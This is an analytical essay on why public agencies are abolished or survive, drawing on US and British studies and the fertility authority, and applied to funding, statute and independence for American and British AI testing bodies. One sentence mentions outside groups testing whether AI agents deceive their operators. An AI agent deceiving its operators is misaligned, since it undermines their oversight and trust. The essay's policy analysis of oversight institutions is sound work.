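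Lewis assumed that each circumstance multiplies this rate by a fixed factor. The rate was about 67 per cent higher when the president belonged to a different party from the president in office when the agency began. It roughly doubled when one party held both the White House and Congress. Agencies founded by statute had about half the rate of those founded by executive action, which a president can often undo alone. Wars multiplied the rate by about two and a half, because presidents reorganised the government to fight them. An agency's size made no clear difference, but Lewis measured it crudely, by whether the agency had its own line in the budget.

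An agency was most at risk of being ended if it was founded when one party had full control of government and the other party later gained full control. Lewis calculates that this raised the risk by 236 per cent, but he added the separate effects together. In this kind of model the effects multiply, which gives about five times the baseline risk.

### When four agencies become one

Lewis counts an agency as ended if the government eliminates it and all its functions, or if its name, location and functions all change, even when its staff and some of its tasks continue.

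Lewis (2004), in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*, notes that the federal government eliminated four smaller drug-enforcement agencies when it created the Drug Enforcement Administration. People who wanted tougher drug policing lost those agencies but got one they preferred. Suppose the four were among ten agencies, and the other six carried on unchanged. By Lewis's rule, 40 per cent ended, but a researcher who counted an ending only when the work stopped would find that none had.

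Lewis acknowledges that he can't separate hostile closures from promotions of this kind. His rule makes sense for his question, which is whether politicians can design an agency that their successors will leave alone, but it is much less useful for finding out whether anyone still does the agency's work.

Libgober (2020), in *Agency Failure and Individual Accountability*, used about 200 million federal employment records from 1974 to 2016 to study what happened to employees of agencies that Congress abolished because it thought they had failed. In most cases, abolition had no detectable effect on whether they kept their government jobs or on what they earned, compared with similar federal employees elsewhere. In 1974, for example, Congress replaced the Commodity Exchange Authority, a weak regulator of futures trading inside the agriculture department, with a new commission and moved the staff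 to it.

The Renegotiation Board, which recovered excess profits from defence contractors, disappeared. By the early 1970s it was short of staff and cleared many large companies' contracts with little analysis. Defence contractors lobbied against renewing it, and its legal authority lapsed in 1976, though Congress kept funding it. President Carter then promoted the board's fiercest internal critic, Goodwin Chase, to chairman, and it began to recover more money. Its funding ran out in March 1979, and the Senate voted about two to one against extending it.

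Libgober suggests that the industry could tolerate a weak board but not a strong one, much as businesses turned against the Federal Trade Commission a year later. Opponents also argued, reasonably, that thousands of Defense Department auditors now checked contracts in advance and that Congress could revive the board cheaply in another war.

### Protection from the president

Congress sometimes shields an agency from the White House by giving its leaders fixed terms, requiring a balance of parties among them, or letting the agency send its budget request to Congress without the usual White House review. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, has both a party balance and special budget rules.

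Lewis tested whether shielded agencies last longer, using a slightly corrected list of 423 agencies. He estimated that an agency outside normal budget review had a nearly 60 per cent chance of surviving fifty years, compared with 20 per cent for others. A party-balance requirement more than doubled the chance of survival. Regulators had a 48 per cent chance, compared with 25 per cent for other agencies, regardless of their legal protections. These figures are largely projections because his data cover only 52 years.

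The evidence for fixed terms was the weakest. They raised the estimated chance of surviving fifty years from about 25 to 35 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to luck. Lewis thinks shielded agencies last because they stay close to what the middle of Congress wants instead of following each new president, but he assumed this rather than measuring it. Politicians who care enough to protect an agency at its founding may also defend it later, so the legal protections may explain less of its survival than they seem to.

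### Age and the cost of closing

Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, proposed that politicians learn about an agency mainly from rare bad events, such as scandals and disasters. Because closing an agency is costly and hard to reverse, politicians wait until they have seen enough. The risk of closure should therefore be low at first, rise as failures come to light, and fall again for agencies that have gone many years without serious trouble. An older theory held instead that the risk falls every year as agencies gain allies.

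Their data cover 398 agencies, 227 of which ended, and mostly fit this pattern. But the peak in risk is uncertain. The article's summary places it five years after founding, while its conclusion places it at twelve. In the analysis with the fewest assumptions, the risk in the first year was barely distinguishable from the risk in the fifth. Carpenter and Lewis also did not test whether closures followed scandals, so politicians may have had other reasons for waiting.

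Researchers found fewer agency closures when the government ran a large deficit. This is plausible because the government has to pay departing staff, and somebody usually has to take over the agency's duties. Italy closed its nuclear safety agency during a debt crisis, but that agency had almost no departing staff to pay.

### Ministers and quangos in Britain

In Britain one party usually controls both the government and parliament, so a new government can close almost any agency it dislikes. If British politicians behaved like American ones, many agencies would close whenever a different party took power.

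In *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, Greasley and Hanretty (2016) followed 723 public bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008, and recorded 420 terminations. The political distance between the government that founded a body and the government of the day had almost no effect on whether the body was terminated. Regulators had about half the risk of termination of bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this because companies invest more readily if they trust the rules to last, and closing a regulator damages that trust.

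James, Petrovsky and colleagues, in *The Politics of Agency Death*, studied executive agencies between 1989 and 2012. These agencies deliver services, such as issuing driving licences, and are closer to ministers than regulators are. Ministers tended to close agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially those that attracted a lot of media attention. Agencies that missed their targets were no more likely to be closed, and replacement agencies performed no better than the ones they replaced. Agencies that relied less on government funding were somewhat less likely to be closed, which fits the experience of Germany's nuclear inspectors, whose work is funded by plant owners.

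The findings of the two British studies are more compatible than they seem. A minister who wants to make a mark may scrap the work of a predecessor from the same party, and comparing parties would not reveal this.

#### The 2010 closures

In October 2010, after reviewing 901 public bodies, Britain's new coalition government announced that it would abolish many of them, in what newspapers called a "bonfire of the quangos". It said a body would survive if it did precise technical work, made decisions that had to be impartial, or established facts independently of politicians. A parliamentary committee found that departments had applied these tests inconsistently.

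O'Leary (2015), in *Agency termination in the UK*, looked for other explanations and found that advisory bodies were nearly five times less likely to survive the review than other bodies. Older bodies were slightly more likely to survive, and the party that had founded a body made no significant difference. Together, these three factors predicted the government's decision correctly in 71 per cent of cases. Guessing the more common outcome every time would have been right in 63 per cent, so the factors leave a lot unexplained.

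O'Leary argues that ministers chose to abolish advisory bodies mainly because they were easy to close. Most had no staff or offices of their own, and few people outside government depended on them, so closing one, such as the Advisory Committee on Packaging, was unlikely to provoke protest. The study measured what the government proposed in 2010 rather than actual closures, and only 56 of the 192 bodies due for abolition had closed by January 2012.

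The advice sometimes continued. The Institute for Government, a think tank, found that ministers were abolishing very few of the functions on the list outright, and O'Leary notes that many advisory bodies became panels inside departments. Advisers on such panels may know as much as before but find it harder to publish something the minister dislikes.

### Why the arts endowment survived

Support from outside government may explain why some unpopular agencies survive. Shockley (2012), in *Policy Networks and the U.S. Congressional Efforts to Terminate Four Federal Agencies*, compared four agencies that Congress tried to end in the 1980s or 1990s. Congress closed the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline fares and routes; the Interstate Commerce Commission, which regulated railways and lorries; and the Office of Technology Assessment. The National Endowment for the Arts, which funds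 artists and arts organisations, survived.

Shockley argues that the endowment survived because it belonged to a lively policy network, a set of organisations that deal with an agency and with one another. The endowment shares its grant money with arts agencies in every state, so a vote to close it threatened arts funding in each senator's home state. The Office of Technology Assessment had no comparable group across the country that would lose money or services without it.

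The comparison is less convincing for the two transport regulators. They also had organised clients, and most airlines at first opposed the deregulation that ended the Civil Aeronautics Board. By the time each regulator closed, Congress had already abolished most of the rules it enforced. This lack of remaining work explains the closures at least as well as a weak network does, and it also fits the loss of Italy's nuclear agency after the 2011 referendum.

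The endowment survived, but the anger still damaged it. Conservatives had attacked it for years over grants connected with art they considered obscene, and Congress cut its budget by almost 40 per cent in 1996. A safety agency that relied on its clients for protection would run a further risk, because its best-organised clients are often the companies it is supposed to oversee.

### Closure is a poor measure of lost oversight

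All these studies of survival count legal endings, which are a poor guide to whether oversight got weaker. The end of the Atomic Energy Commission led to a better regulator, while the Federal Trade Commission lost much of its capacity without closing. Carpenter and Lewis accept that budget cuts can effectively end an agency that still exists in law, but they considered this rare and did not measure it. Counting closures also misses cases where a minister replaces an agency's experts or ignores their findings.

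A count of agencies that survive or end misses cases like Britain's Food Standards Agency, which survived but lost some of its duties. The government founded it in 2000 after a decade of food scares, including BSE, had destroyed public confidence in the agriculture ministry. In 2010 newspapers reported that ministers might abolish it. Greasley and Hanretty think ministers spared the agency because they needed it to be credible, but ministers still took over its work on food labelling and on checking that food was what the label claimed. The National Audit Office later linked those changes to the scandal over horse meat in ready meals sold as beef.

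None of the studies isolates the effect of public hostility to a technology. Media attention comes closest, but newspapers also write about agencies that people like. *Agency Duration under Political Pressure*, by Yeşilkağit and Timmermans, offers a more direct test. It uses the Dutch monarch's yearly speeches on the government's plans to measure whether an issue was rising on the political agenda, and compares this with how long agencies lasted. But an issue can rise on the agenda either because people want more regulation or because they want less.

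The American AI testing centre, CAISSI, had several of the features that Lewis linked to an early end. The Biden administration founded it without a statute, the next president came from the other party, and Republicans controlled both the White House and Congress in 2025 and 2026. The centre is still open, and its two name changes and new mission would not count as a closure under Lewis's rule because it never left its parent agency. Democrats take control of Congress in January, and Lewis's estimates suggest that divided government should roughly halve the risk of abolition. But divided government would do little to stop the White House from supervising the centre's staff or holding back its reports.

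## How a safety institution can avoid depending on one bargain

The White House could interfere with the American testing centre so easily because the centre has always depended on other people's goodwill. Companies lent it their models, and two presidents kept it for different reasons. Many new safety institutions start with a founding bargain like this, an exchange that gets them created or tolerated. An institution probably has to benefit someone to open at all, but it becomes vulnerable when one party loses interest and nobody else has a reason to step in.

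### Five bargains behind AI testing

In the simplest of these bargains, companies voluntarily give testers access to their models in return for light rules. Any company can end the bargain by withholding its next model. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy (2026), in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, point out that companies now grant access one release at a time, at their own discretion and under non-disclosure agreements. If a leading company stopped, testers could no longer examine its unreleased models, and its rivals would have less reason to put up with delays and awkward findings.

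A testing body can also survive by helping the industry it tests. Since 2025 the American centre has had to promote American AI as well as test it, which gave a president who dislikes regulation a reason to keep the centre. This bargain is the most exposed to a backlash, because a government elected to rein in AI companies would see little point in an office that helps them and would have some grounds for doubting its findings.

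A patron in office can protect a small body until an election, a resignation or a quarrel. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as the American centre's director, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. In Britain, the AI Security Institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. That probably helps the institute now, but a new prime minister could choose another adviser, and the institute would then lose influence and perhaps later money.

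A safety institution that is useful to national security wins friends in both parties. But security agencies can break this bargain by doing the tests themselves or classifying the results, so the institution loses its freedom to publish first, as seems to have happened in Washington in June 2026. Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the National Security Agency, and the other two writers warn that a body with early access to every leading model would become a prime target for spies. Some of its findings would also be valuable secrets, giving the agencies a respectable reason to want control.

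The largest bargain on offer would trade federal safety rules for an end to state ones. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a detailed version, a discussion draft called the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It would require the largest developers to publish and follow safety plans, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors. It would bar states from regulating the development of AI models but still let them regulate how the models are used.

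*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, presented the draft AI bill's preemption of state laws as raising the best state rules to national standards. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have replaced the safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. It would also have ended California's requirement that developers publish summaries of their training data. That September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined groups ranging from Public Citizen to the Institute for Family Studies in a letter to the Senate, urging Congress not to "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards".

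The companies' main duties, the ban on state laws and the centre itself would all expire three years after the bill became law, so if Congress let the federal rules lapse, states could regulate again. But companies would have up to a year to publish their plans and hire auditors, while the clause banning state laws includes no delay. California and New York could therefore lose their rules months before the federal ones took full effect.

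A president could also break this bargain by appointing officials who ignore the companies' reports. The draft partly remedies this by letting state attorneys general request the reports and sue companies themselves.

The trade has not gone through. Transformer reports that objections to the ban on state laws all but ended the draft's chances in the current Congress. In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, but it still overrode state safeguards, which ARI criticized in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

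### Why some support lasts

The sociologist Mark Suchman's *Managing Legitimacy* (1995) distinguishes three kinds of legitimacy, which help to explain why support won with favours is fragile. Pragmatic legitimacy comes from people who benefit from an institution. Moral legitimacy comes from people who think it does the right thing in the right way. An institution has cognitive legitimacy when people take it for granted and can hardly imagine doing without it, as most people do with fire brigades. Pragmatic support is usually the easiest to win and to lose, and all five AI bargains rely mainly on it.

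In *Governing in Europe* (1999), the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf describes two things that can give an institution the right to make decisions that bind people. One is participation, meaning that the people affected had a say. The other is results, meaning that the institution solves their problems well. A safety institution has trouble relying on results because people don't see the disasters it prevents, so it may need participation more than a road-building agency does. But participation can't make up for bad tests, and people who took part may still reject a decision that went against them.

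In *Reputation and Power* (2010), a history of the FDA, Daniel Carpenter argues that the agency's power came largely from its reputation among several audiences. Scientists cared whether its reviewers were competent, lawyers whether its procedures were fair, and patients whether it protected them or kept them waiting. If a company attacked the FDA, the agency could appeal to doctors, legislators or the public. The audiences also limit what an agency can do, because a decision that pleases one may offend another. In the 1980s, for example, AIDS patients wanted faster approvals, which worried some scientists.

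Terry Moe is more pessimistic. He writes in *The Politics of Bureaucratic Structure* (1989) that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective." He argues that an agency's opponents help to write the law that creates it, so the compromises that get it founded may also stop it from working. In 1970, for example, Congress split workplace safety between three bodies. One writes rules and inspects, another does research, and a third hears employers' appeals. Unions had wanted the Labor Department in charge, and employers and their allies had resisted. An agency's supporters can also weaken it. If they fear losing the next election, they impose detailed procedures on it so that their successors can't redirect it.

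In Carpenter's history, the FDA began with weak powers and gained stronger ones after disasters. This suggests that an agency can overcome a poor start, but Moe's examples suggest that many never do.

### Britain's embryo authority

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority licenses fertility clinics and research on human embryos. It came out of a bitter public dispute and has survived two government plans to abolish it.

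The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body, was born in Oldham in 1978. IVF left some embryos unused, and scientists wanted to study them. In 1982 the British government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend rules. The members included the biologist Anne McLaren, several doctors and a theologian. In 1984 they proposed a licensing authority with many lay members and a chair from outside medicine. They also proposed that embryo research be legal until 14 days after fertilisation and a crime after that.

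Three members of Warnock's committee opposed all research on embryos, and another four opposed creating embryos for research. Warnock defended the 14-day limit partly because the first trace of the body's main axis appears at about that time. She also wanted a limit that everyone could understand and an inspector could check by counting days.

Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister, introduced a bill to forbid keeping an embryo for any purpose except helping a particular woman to have a child. In February 1985 the House of Commons supported it by 238 votes to 66. Opponents used delaying tactics until the bill ran out of parliamentary time.

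The vote frightened scientists and doctors into regulating themselves. That year the Medical Research Council and the professional body for obstetricians set up a Voluntary Licensing Authority of experts and lay members. It visited clinics, reviewed research projects and published guidelines and annual reports. It had no legal power, so a clinic that defied it risked only bad publicity. In 1989 it became the Interim Licensing Authority, a name that reminded ministers they had promised a law. Today's AI institutes are in a similar position, although AI companies have never come so close to a ban.

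Scientists, doctors and families affected by inherited diseases formed a campaign called Progress to defend embryo research. In April 1990 a team in London reported the first pregnancies from embryos screened to avoid such a disease. The government had drafted two versions of the bill's central clause, one allowing research and one banning it, and let members of the Commons vote by conscience. Days after the London report, they voted to allow research by 364 to 193.

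The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the permanent Authority, which opened in August 1991. Nobody may create an embryo outside the body, store one or do research on one without a licence from the Authority, and breaking the main rules is a crime. Neither the chair nor the deputy may be a doctor or an embryo researcher, and doctors and embryo researchers together must hold fewer than half of the other seats.

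#### Two attempts to abolish it

From 2004 the Labour government planned to merge the Authority with the regulator of human tissue. It gave up in 2007 after a committee of both houses of parliament objected that the merged body would lack expertise. In 2010 the coalition government, as part of a wider effort to reduce the number of public bodies, planned to transfer most of the Authority's work to the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and care homes, and the rest to a new research regulator.

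Patients' groups, scientists and members of the House of Lords objected to the plan. In March 2012 the Commons Public Accounts Committee, alarmed by the Care Quality Commission's failures in its existing work, said the commission should not take on fertility clinics as well. Most people who answered a government consultation later that year also opposed the transfer. Ministers dropped the plan in January 2013 and ordered a review of the Authority's efficiency instead. Clinics' fees already paid for most of the Authority's work, so abolishing it would have saved taxpayers little.

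#### Plural support or another bargain?

The 1990 Act was a bargain in which scientists got permission to do research and protection from a ban, and worried members of parliament got a fixed 14-day limit backed by criminal penalties. An arrangement can look well supported for decades if nobody has had much reason to break it. Scientists had little reason to break the limit at the time, because nobody could keep a human embryo alive in a laboratory for anywhere near 14 days. Two teams first came close in 2016.

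By 2010, different groups defended the Authority for different reasons. Patients wanted inspectors who understood IVF, many scientists wanted predictable licences, and members of the Lords wanted to protect limits that parliament had debated at length. Some leading fertility doctors, including Robert Winston, had long criticised the Authority, so it did not depend on the whole profession's support. Opponents of all embryo research never accepted its moral basis, but they could argue their case in parliament each time scientists wanted the law widened, as they did in 2001, 2008 and 2015.

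The Authority seems to have started with a bargain and gained other support over twenty years. The evidence can't show how much that support mattered in 2013, because the lack of a suitable successor and the small savings alone might have been enough to stop the plan. A better test may come from the Authority's 2024 recommendation to extend the research limit from 14 to 28 days, a change only parliament can make. Some people who accepted 14 days as a permanent line may feel that scientists are going back on their word.

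### Taking supporters away one at a time

A removal test helps show whether an institution with many partners still depends on any one of them. The test is to list everyone whose cooperation the institution relies on and ask, for each, how much of its oversight capacity would remain if they alone withdrew.

Having more supporters makes an institution safer only if it can survive losing some of them. Suppose an institution has four supporters, and each has a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing in a given year, independently of the others. If the institution needs all four, its chance of surviving the year is 0.9^4, or about 66 per cent. If it needs only one, the chance is 1 − 0.1^4, or 99.99 per cent. Adding a fifth such supporter would lower the first figure and raise the second. In practice, one election can remove several supporters at once, so withdrawals are not independent and the second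 figure is far too optimistic.

| Who withdraws | Fertility authority | US centre | UK institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of government and ministers | Keeps its licensing powers unless parliament agrees to change them; ministers still choose new members | Could lose its director, its reports and its existence | Could lose its money and existence; has survived one change of party |
| Leading companies or clinics | Clinics can't legally do IVF without a licence | Loses unreleased models; can test public ones | The same |
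| Security agencies | No effect | Loses advice on weapons and hacking; might publish more | Loses partners and some expertise |
| Main funder | Would need a new law to replace clinics' fees | Loses most of its work within a year or so | The same |

The Authority does best, but ministers appoint its members, so a hostile health secretary could gradually change its outlook by replacing members as their terms end. Robert F. Kennedy Jr. used a similar power over the American vaccine advisers. A statute that guarantees a body's existence and duties may do little to protect its independence.

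The American centre does worst. It can do some of its work without the cooperation of every leading company, since it can buy access to public models and download others. But if the president alone withdrew his support, the centre could be left with almost nothing. Even with all its supporters, it has little influence. Transformer reports that it seems to have tested Anthropic's newest models days before the government restricted them in June 2026, and that the results hardly affected the decision.

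The British institute has as little legal protection as the American centre, but it is somewhat safer in practice. According to Transformer, OpenAI and Anthropic have published lists of weaknesses that the institute found in their models, and the same documents list none found by the American centre. The companies get free security work in return for access, so they have a reason to continue whoever is in power. The institute's budget is also much larger than the American centre's, even after a government loan raised the centre's 2026 funding to about $15 million by Transformer's count.

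### A basis in law

Putting the American centre into statute would stop a president from closing it without Congress, and agencies founded by statute have ended less often than those founded by executive action. A bill called the AI Security and Innovation Act would do this, authorise $20 million a year, and order a study of moving the centre out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. Transformer reports that some members of the House Science Committee have discussed moving it to the energy, defence or state departments, because the Commerce Department's main job is to promote business.

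The drawback of a statute is that opponents can write weaknesses into it, as Moe would predict. Under Obernolte and Trahan's draft, the centre would need a company's consent to publish information the company had shared for the centre's testing and research, and no government could use that information to regulate the company's related activity. These clauses might persuade more companies to cooperate. But if the centre found something alarming in a voluntary evaluation, it would need the developer's permission to warn the public.

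The three-year expiry is another weakness, because it would give the centre's opponents a date on which to attack it, as the Federal Trade Commission's opponents did when its funding came up for renewal in 1980. The expiry would also let Congress correct mistakes in a fast-moving field. A compulsory review every three years would keep most of that benefit, with the law staying in force unless Congress repealed it.

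### Who pays and who picks the auditor

The draft authorised $100 million a year for three years, though Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. The centre could also have charged fees to auditors and the largest developers and spent them without another vote, which would have protected it from a hostile budget committee. However, fees give a regulator no such protection until they are collected, as Italy's nuclear inspectorate has found.

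Funding a regulator with fees from the companies it oversees seems most dangerous when those companies can leave or pick their examiner. Many people object that a regulator paid by companies will come to serve them. Nguyen and colleagues compare AI companies that fund their own evaluators to the banks that paid credit-rating agencies to grade their investments before the 2008 financial crisis. The comparison is a good one, but the banks could also take their business to a friendlier agency. A British clinic that dislikes the fertility authority still has to pay its fees and can't choose another regulator.

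Obernolte and Trahan would let each large developer choose its own private auditor from those the centre had licensed. At least twice a year, the developer would hire an auditor and give it access to staff, systems and unredacted records. The director could revoke the licence of an auditor that lost its independence. But a lenient auditor could still expect more customers, and victims of a catastrophe could sue it only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. Without some protection from lawsuits, auditors might not be able to get insurance. The later bill added a yearly government report on whether the auditors were independent of the industry (Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, *FRONTIER Act Section by Section*, 2026).

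*We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), a Federation of American Scientists memo by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from AI companies and decide which auditor examined which company. An auditor could then be tough on a company without losing its next contract. But companies would opt in to the fees, so they could presumably opt out again. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a similar pooled fund under an independent non-profit. The non-profit would be better protected from a president than a federal clearinghouse would be, but it could not compel anyone to pay.

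#### Hassabis's standards body

In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposes a new standards body, funded mostly by the industry and supervised by the federal government. He models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. Independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers would sit on the board. Companies would at first volunteer their most advanced models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before deployment in the United States.

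The heads of Microsoft and several other technology companies welcomed the idea, Fortune (2026) reported. By July the White House was reviewing a similar proposal, according to Nguyen and colleagues. Hassabis said he hoped to have the body working before the end of the year (Axios, *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026).

Industry money could attract experts who would not work for a government salary, and compulsory tests would end the reliance on voluntary access. But Hassabis does not say who would decide when the tests were good enough to become compulsory. If companies had a say, they could keep the tests voluntary for years. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, prefers a federal agency that could block releases from the day it opened, according to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026). The government would have real power immediately,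 but a president who disliked a company could use that power to hurt it.

Nguyen and colleagues propose using only money from outside the industry to fund the work of defining what counts as safe. Companies would pay for shared testing equipment, and public-interest institutions would run the tests. Each company would sign a single agreement to provide both money and access to its models, including unreleased ones, for several years, so that it could not quietly withdraw either. This looks like the best of the funding plans, though it leaves open where enough outside money would come from.

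### Who appoints the head

Under the June draft, the commerce secretary would have appointed the centre's director, and the draft specified neither a fixed term nor grounds for dismissal. The FRONTIER Act gives the main role to a new under secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that the commerce secretary would appoint this official too, without a Senate vote, although the department's other under secretaries need one. Both versions would leave the centre dependent on the commerce secretary, which is its greatest weakness.

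The usual remedies are a fixed term and a board with members from both parties. There is better evidence that party balance helps an agency survive than that fixed terms do, though boards can be slow and split along party lines. In the United States, a six-year term also gives little protection if a president can ignore it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened agencies' independence, including *Slaughter*, a case about the president's dismissal of a federal trade commissioner.

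One way to avoid depending on a single bargain is to put some of the testing under Congress. An AI testing team in the Government Accountability Office, whose head the president cannot dismiss, could survive a hostile president. It could not license or ban models, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1986 that an officer whom only Congress can remove may not carry out the laws. It would also depend on Congress for money, as did the Office of Technology Assessment, which closed in 1995 after Congress stopped funding it.

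### Publication and investigation

A legal duty to publish would have made the reported order of June 2026 much harder to give. The June draft requires periodic redacted summaries of the auditors' findings and a yearly incident report that does not identify companies. Readers could learn that the industry had a problem but not which model to avoid.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest agreeing on three levels of disclosure before the first test: public ratings, confidential findings for the company, and classified details of dangerous abilities. Their reason is that officials tend to classify more and more when nobody has set a limit. However, companies may share less with a tester that must publish. Compulsory access would solve that, which is a reason to create the duty to publish and the duty to give access together.

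Investigating incidents could also win a safety body support from people who don't read test reports. Under the draft, companies would normally have to report a serious incident within 15 days, and members of the public could submit reports too. But nobody would be specifically responsible for finding out what went wrong and telling the public, as the National Transportation Safety Board is after an air crash. The board's conclusions about the cause of a crash cannot be used as evidence in a suit for damages, so companies and crews are less afraid to help. An AI equivalent would need similar protection, which victims' families might reasonably resent.

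### The public and other testers

Lay members gave the British fertility authority a defence against the charge that doctors were regulating themselves. Nguyen and colleagues want something similar for AI, with seats for public-interest groups and allied governments, as well as protected funding for studies of AI's effects on people's rights. They argue that the public won't trust a body that measures only what companies and security agencies fear.

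Participation is slow, and the people who take part may not be typical. In 2015, parliament allowed a treatment that uses DNA from a third person to prevent inherited disease. Earlier surveys had found the general public fairly favourable, but most people who answered an open government consultation on the rules were against it. A body that relied on those replies would have misjudged public opinion, so it needs random samples as well as open meetings. Representatives also have to be able to lose a vote and stay on, or each of them will in effect hold a veto.

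Several independent testers would make it harder for anyone to suppress a finding. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the government sets safety standards and licensed organisations compete to check whether AI systems meet them. Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, proposed in October that government and outside groups share the testing. In Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026), an aide suggests that government experts could test whether a model helps to design weapons, while outside groups test whether AI agents deceive their operators.

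Extra testing organisations are a poor safeguard if they all need permission from the same companies or a licence from the same official. They would also compete for the few skilled people available, and each one with access to unreleased models would be another target for thieves. Two or three with separate funding and a shared legal right of access would probably be safer than one or twenty.

### Should elected politicians have less control?

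A serious objection to these protections is that each takes some control away from elected politicians. If a party wins an election by promising to halt AI development, or to speed it up, regulators with fixed terms and independent funding should not be able to stop it from doing so. A protected body can also be wrong for years, as critics say the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was about the harm caused by delay.

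The objection applies more to decisions than to findings. Parliament set the 14-day limit, and the fertility authority applies it. An AI body could work the same way. Congress would decide how much risk to accept and which models to forbid, while the testers would have protected rights to examine the models and publish what they found. Politicians could overrule the testers openly and answer for it at the next election. Choosing what to test would still be partly a political judgement, but open budgets, regular outside reviews and a power to dismiss the head for stated misconduct would provide some control over it.

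A body with many audiences may also try to please all of them and end up doing nothing well. The June draft, for example, lists 27 duties for the centre. They include testing advanced models and licensing auditors, but also detecting fake images, finding uses for AI against fraud and listing occupations that need more training. Each duty might win the centre another supporter in Congress. Even with $100 million a year, the staff would struggle to do them all, and a director who wanted to avoid trouble could spend the money on the uncontroversial ones.

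The fertility authority answers to patients, clinics, scientists, religious critics and parliament, but most of its work concerns clinics, embryos and their records. An AI testing body could likewise listen to unions, parents and people living near data centres without taking over employment policy or electricity prices. It would have to tell some of them that their main worry was another agency's responsibility, and it might lose their support.
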